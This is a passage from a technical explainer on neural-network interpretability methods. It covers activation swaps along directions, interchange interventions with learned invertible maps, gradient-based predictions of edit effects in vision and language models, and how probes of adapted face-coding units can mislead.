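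Swapping the activation along a direction, instead of swapping whole units, can produce an effect through a route the network never uses. Suppose one unit is 1 for smiling faces and −1 for neutral ones, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A second unit is 0 for every face, and the output equals its value. The neutral face then gives (−1, 0) and the smiling face (1, 0). Replacing either unit's value for the neutral face with its value for the smiling face leaves the output at 0. Replacing the component along the diagonal (1, 1) instead turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), which raises the output to 1. The diagonal appears to carry the smile only because the swap activates the second unit, which no face activates.

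In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that, under this definition, explanations most people would accept would also count as illusions, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the swaps. Swapping the two parts of the diagonal separately, as in the example, at least shows when an effect depends on a normally silent unit.

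### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers also use swaps to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, an algorithm might check whether two shapes match, store the answer as a variable, and use it in a later step. The experimenter swaps that variable between two runs of the algorithm, makes a corresponding swap in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. The proportion of swaps for which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

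The variable may not correspond to any one unit, so the experimenter trains an invertible map φ that expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates. The swap exchanges some of these coordinates, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into ordinary activations. Training adjusts φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, so φ's capacity raises the same problem as a probe's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

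1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every input produces different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network already solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Under the second, every input leaves distinct activity, so φ can identify the input from that activity and compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap. Under the third, some activity leads to each answer, so φ can map the swapped coordinates to activity that gives the right one. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random real-valued weights almost certainly meet the second condition. The third can fail in theory, because the last step of a language model may make some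 outputs unreachable, but this seems to be rare in practice.

For face coding, the theorem means that an unrestricted map could align the same network both with an algorithm that subtracts a norm and with one that compares faces with stored cases, as long as both algorithms give the same answers as the network. The exchange of code and decoder described earlier leaves the same ambiguity in reported values, but here it remains even though the experimenter can record and change every unit.

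The experiments show that ordinary training can find such maps. In one task, a small three-layer network learned almost perfectly to judge, from four vectors, whether the first pair matched if and only if the second pair did. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which seems to show where the network does the comparison. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent even for a network with random weights.

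The other task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, the next one begins "Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm stores which name appears again and answers with the other one. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly weighted models of every size. The random networks do not solve the task, so they fall outside the theorem, and the map must have supplied much of the computation.

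Overfitting is a reasonable objection to such a map. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and in one experiment the learned map failed on test sentences containing names absent from its training data. But the maps in the main experiments worked on new examples, so a standard test set would not have exposed the problem. Withholding whole categories of input, such as names, is a more demanding test.

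Restricting φ to linear maps gives more sensible results. In the largest model, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training, while a complex map fitted equally well throughout. This suggests that the linear map depends on something the model has learned. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have contributed some of the answer. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and advise deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect a linear code.

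### One change, several effects

If a change in activity is small, calculus gives its effect on the output without any trained map. Let m_q be the output of interest, such as the score for one answer minus the score for another. The gradient ∇m_q lists how fast this output changes as each unit's activity increases. A small internal change δ*h* then changes the output by approximately

∇m_q · δ*h*.

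Suppose δ*h* = (1, −1), so one unit becomes more active and another less. If the output's gradient is (1, 1), the effects cancel and the output doesn't change. If it is (1, 0), the output rises by 1, and if it is (0, 1), the output falls by 1. A probe that subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's changes by 2 in all three cases, so it shows that the activity changed but not how that change affects the output.

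The formula is exact if the output is a weighted sum of the activity, and approximate otherwise. For example, if the output is max(0, *h* − 1) and *h* is 0, the derivative is 0, yet raising *h* by 3 raises the output to 2. In the preprint *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) tested such predictions by blending a faint texture into the backgrounds of bird photographs. In one network, the derivative computed for each image correctly predicted in 73 per cent of trials whether the edit would raise or lower the difference between two species' scores. A derivative computed for a different pair of species was right in only 50 per cent of trials.

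Shu also made the same internal edit under different prompts in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompts gave attributes to two named entities and asked about one of the entities. Shu added a fixed vector halfway through the model, with its sign set by whether the attributes matched, and measured the change in the model's preference between two answers. The table gives the average change over 52 pairs of names, in thousandths of a logit. The sign of the change takes into account the attributes and which entity the question was about.

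| Model | Answers | "Direct" prompt | "Alias" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Red or blue | +6.5 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Orange or purple | +6.3 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Red or blue | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Orange or purple | +2.3 | +0.1 |

For red and blue in Qwen2.5, the effect changes sign between prompts. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5.1 to 8.0 thousandths of a logit under the direct prompt and from −2.6 to −0.9 under the alias prompt. The model chose correctly between red and blue 82 per cent of the time under the alias prompt, compared with 77 to 79 per cent under the direct prompts, so confusion doesn't explain the reversal. The effects are tiny, though, as a change of 6.5 thousandths of a logit alters the odds between two answers by less than 1 per cent. Llama-3.2 showed no reversal. The two prompts also differ in wording, length and the position of the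 question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Shu therefore doesn't attribute the reversal to the gradient alone.

A vision experiment in the same preprint takes two readouts from a single run, so the prompt doesn't have to change. Shu selected a group of 384 units in a vision transformer and reduced their response to the background texture by 10 per cent. On average over 264 images, this increased the texture's effect on the choice between coot and brambling by 19 hundred-thousandths of a logit and reduced its effect on the choice between black swan and ruffed grouse by 11. Only 97 of the images showed both shifts individually. A second group of units showed the reverse pattern on average. In the two-unit example, halving the second unit's change turns δ*h* into (1, −0.5). The effect on a readout with gradient (1, 1) then grows from 0 to 0.5, while the effect on one with gradient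 (0, 1) shrinks from −1 to −0.5. Whether a group of units strengthens or weakens a feature's effect therefore depends on the readout. The preprint's results have not yet been independently replicated.

### Probes before and after exposure, and the network's output

In an adapted network, δ*h* is the activity that a test face evokes after exposure minus the activity it evoked before. In the earlier examples, exposure to a masculine face (positive *x*) leaves the unit *R* = 10 + *x* with 70 per cent of its response and the opposed unit *L* = 10 − *x* with 90 per cent. For the average face, the activity goes from (10, 10) to (7, 9), so δ*h* is (−3, −1).

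Several weighted sums report *x* perfectly before exposure but disagree afterwards:

| Readout | Average face before exposure | Average face after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| (*R* − *L*)/2 | 0 | −1 |
| *R* − 10 | 0 | −3 |
| 10 − *L* | 0 | +1 |

Tests with unadapted faces can't show which of these the network uses, because *R* and *L* always add up to 20 before exposure. Linear regression with a small penalty on large weights would give (*R* − *L*)/2, but the network's next layer might have learned 10 − *L*. The probe would then show an aftereffect away from the adaptor, while the network's own output would move towards it.

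A probe fitted before exposure and then held fixed, like Vinken and colleagues' gender classifiers, measures how far exposure has moved the activity along a direction that previously carried the feature. A probe refitted after exposure tests only whether the adapted activity still distinguishes the faces. Here, refitting the same kind of regression would give (7*R* − 9*L* + 32)/13, which equals *x* again, so the aftereffect would vanish even though both units were still suppressed. The network's own output shows how exposure changes its behaviour, and Wang's word probabilities measure only that output.
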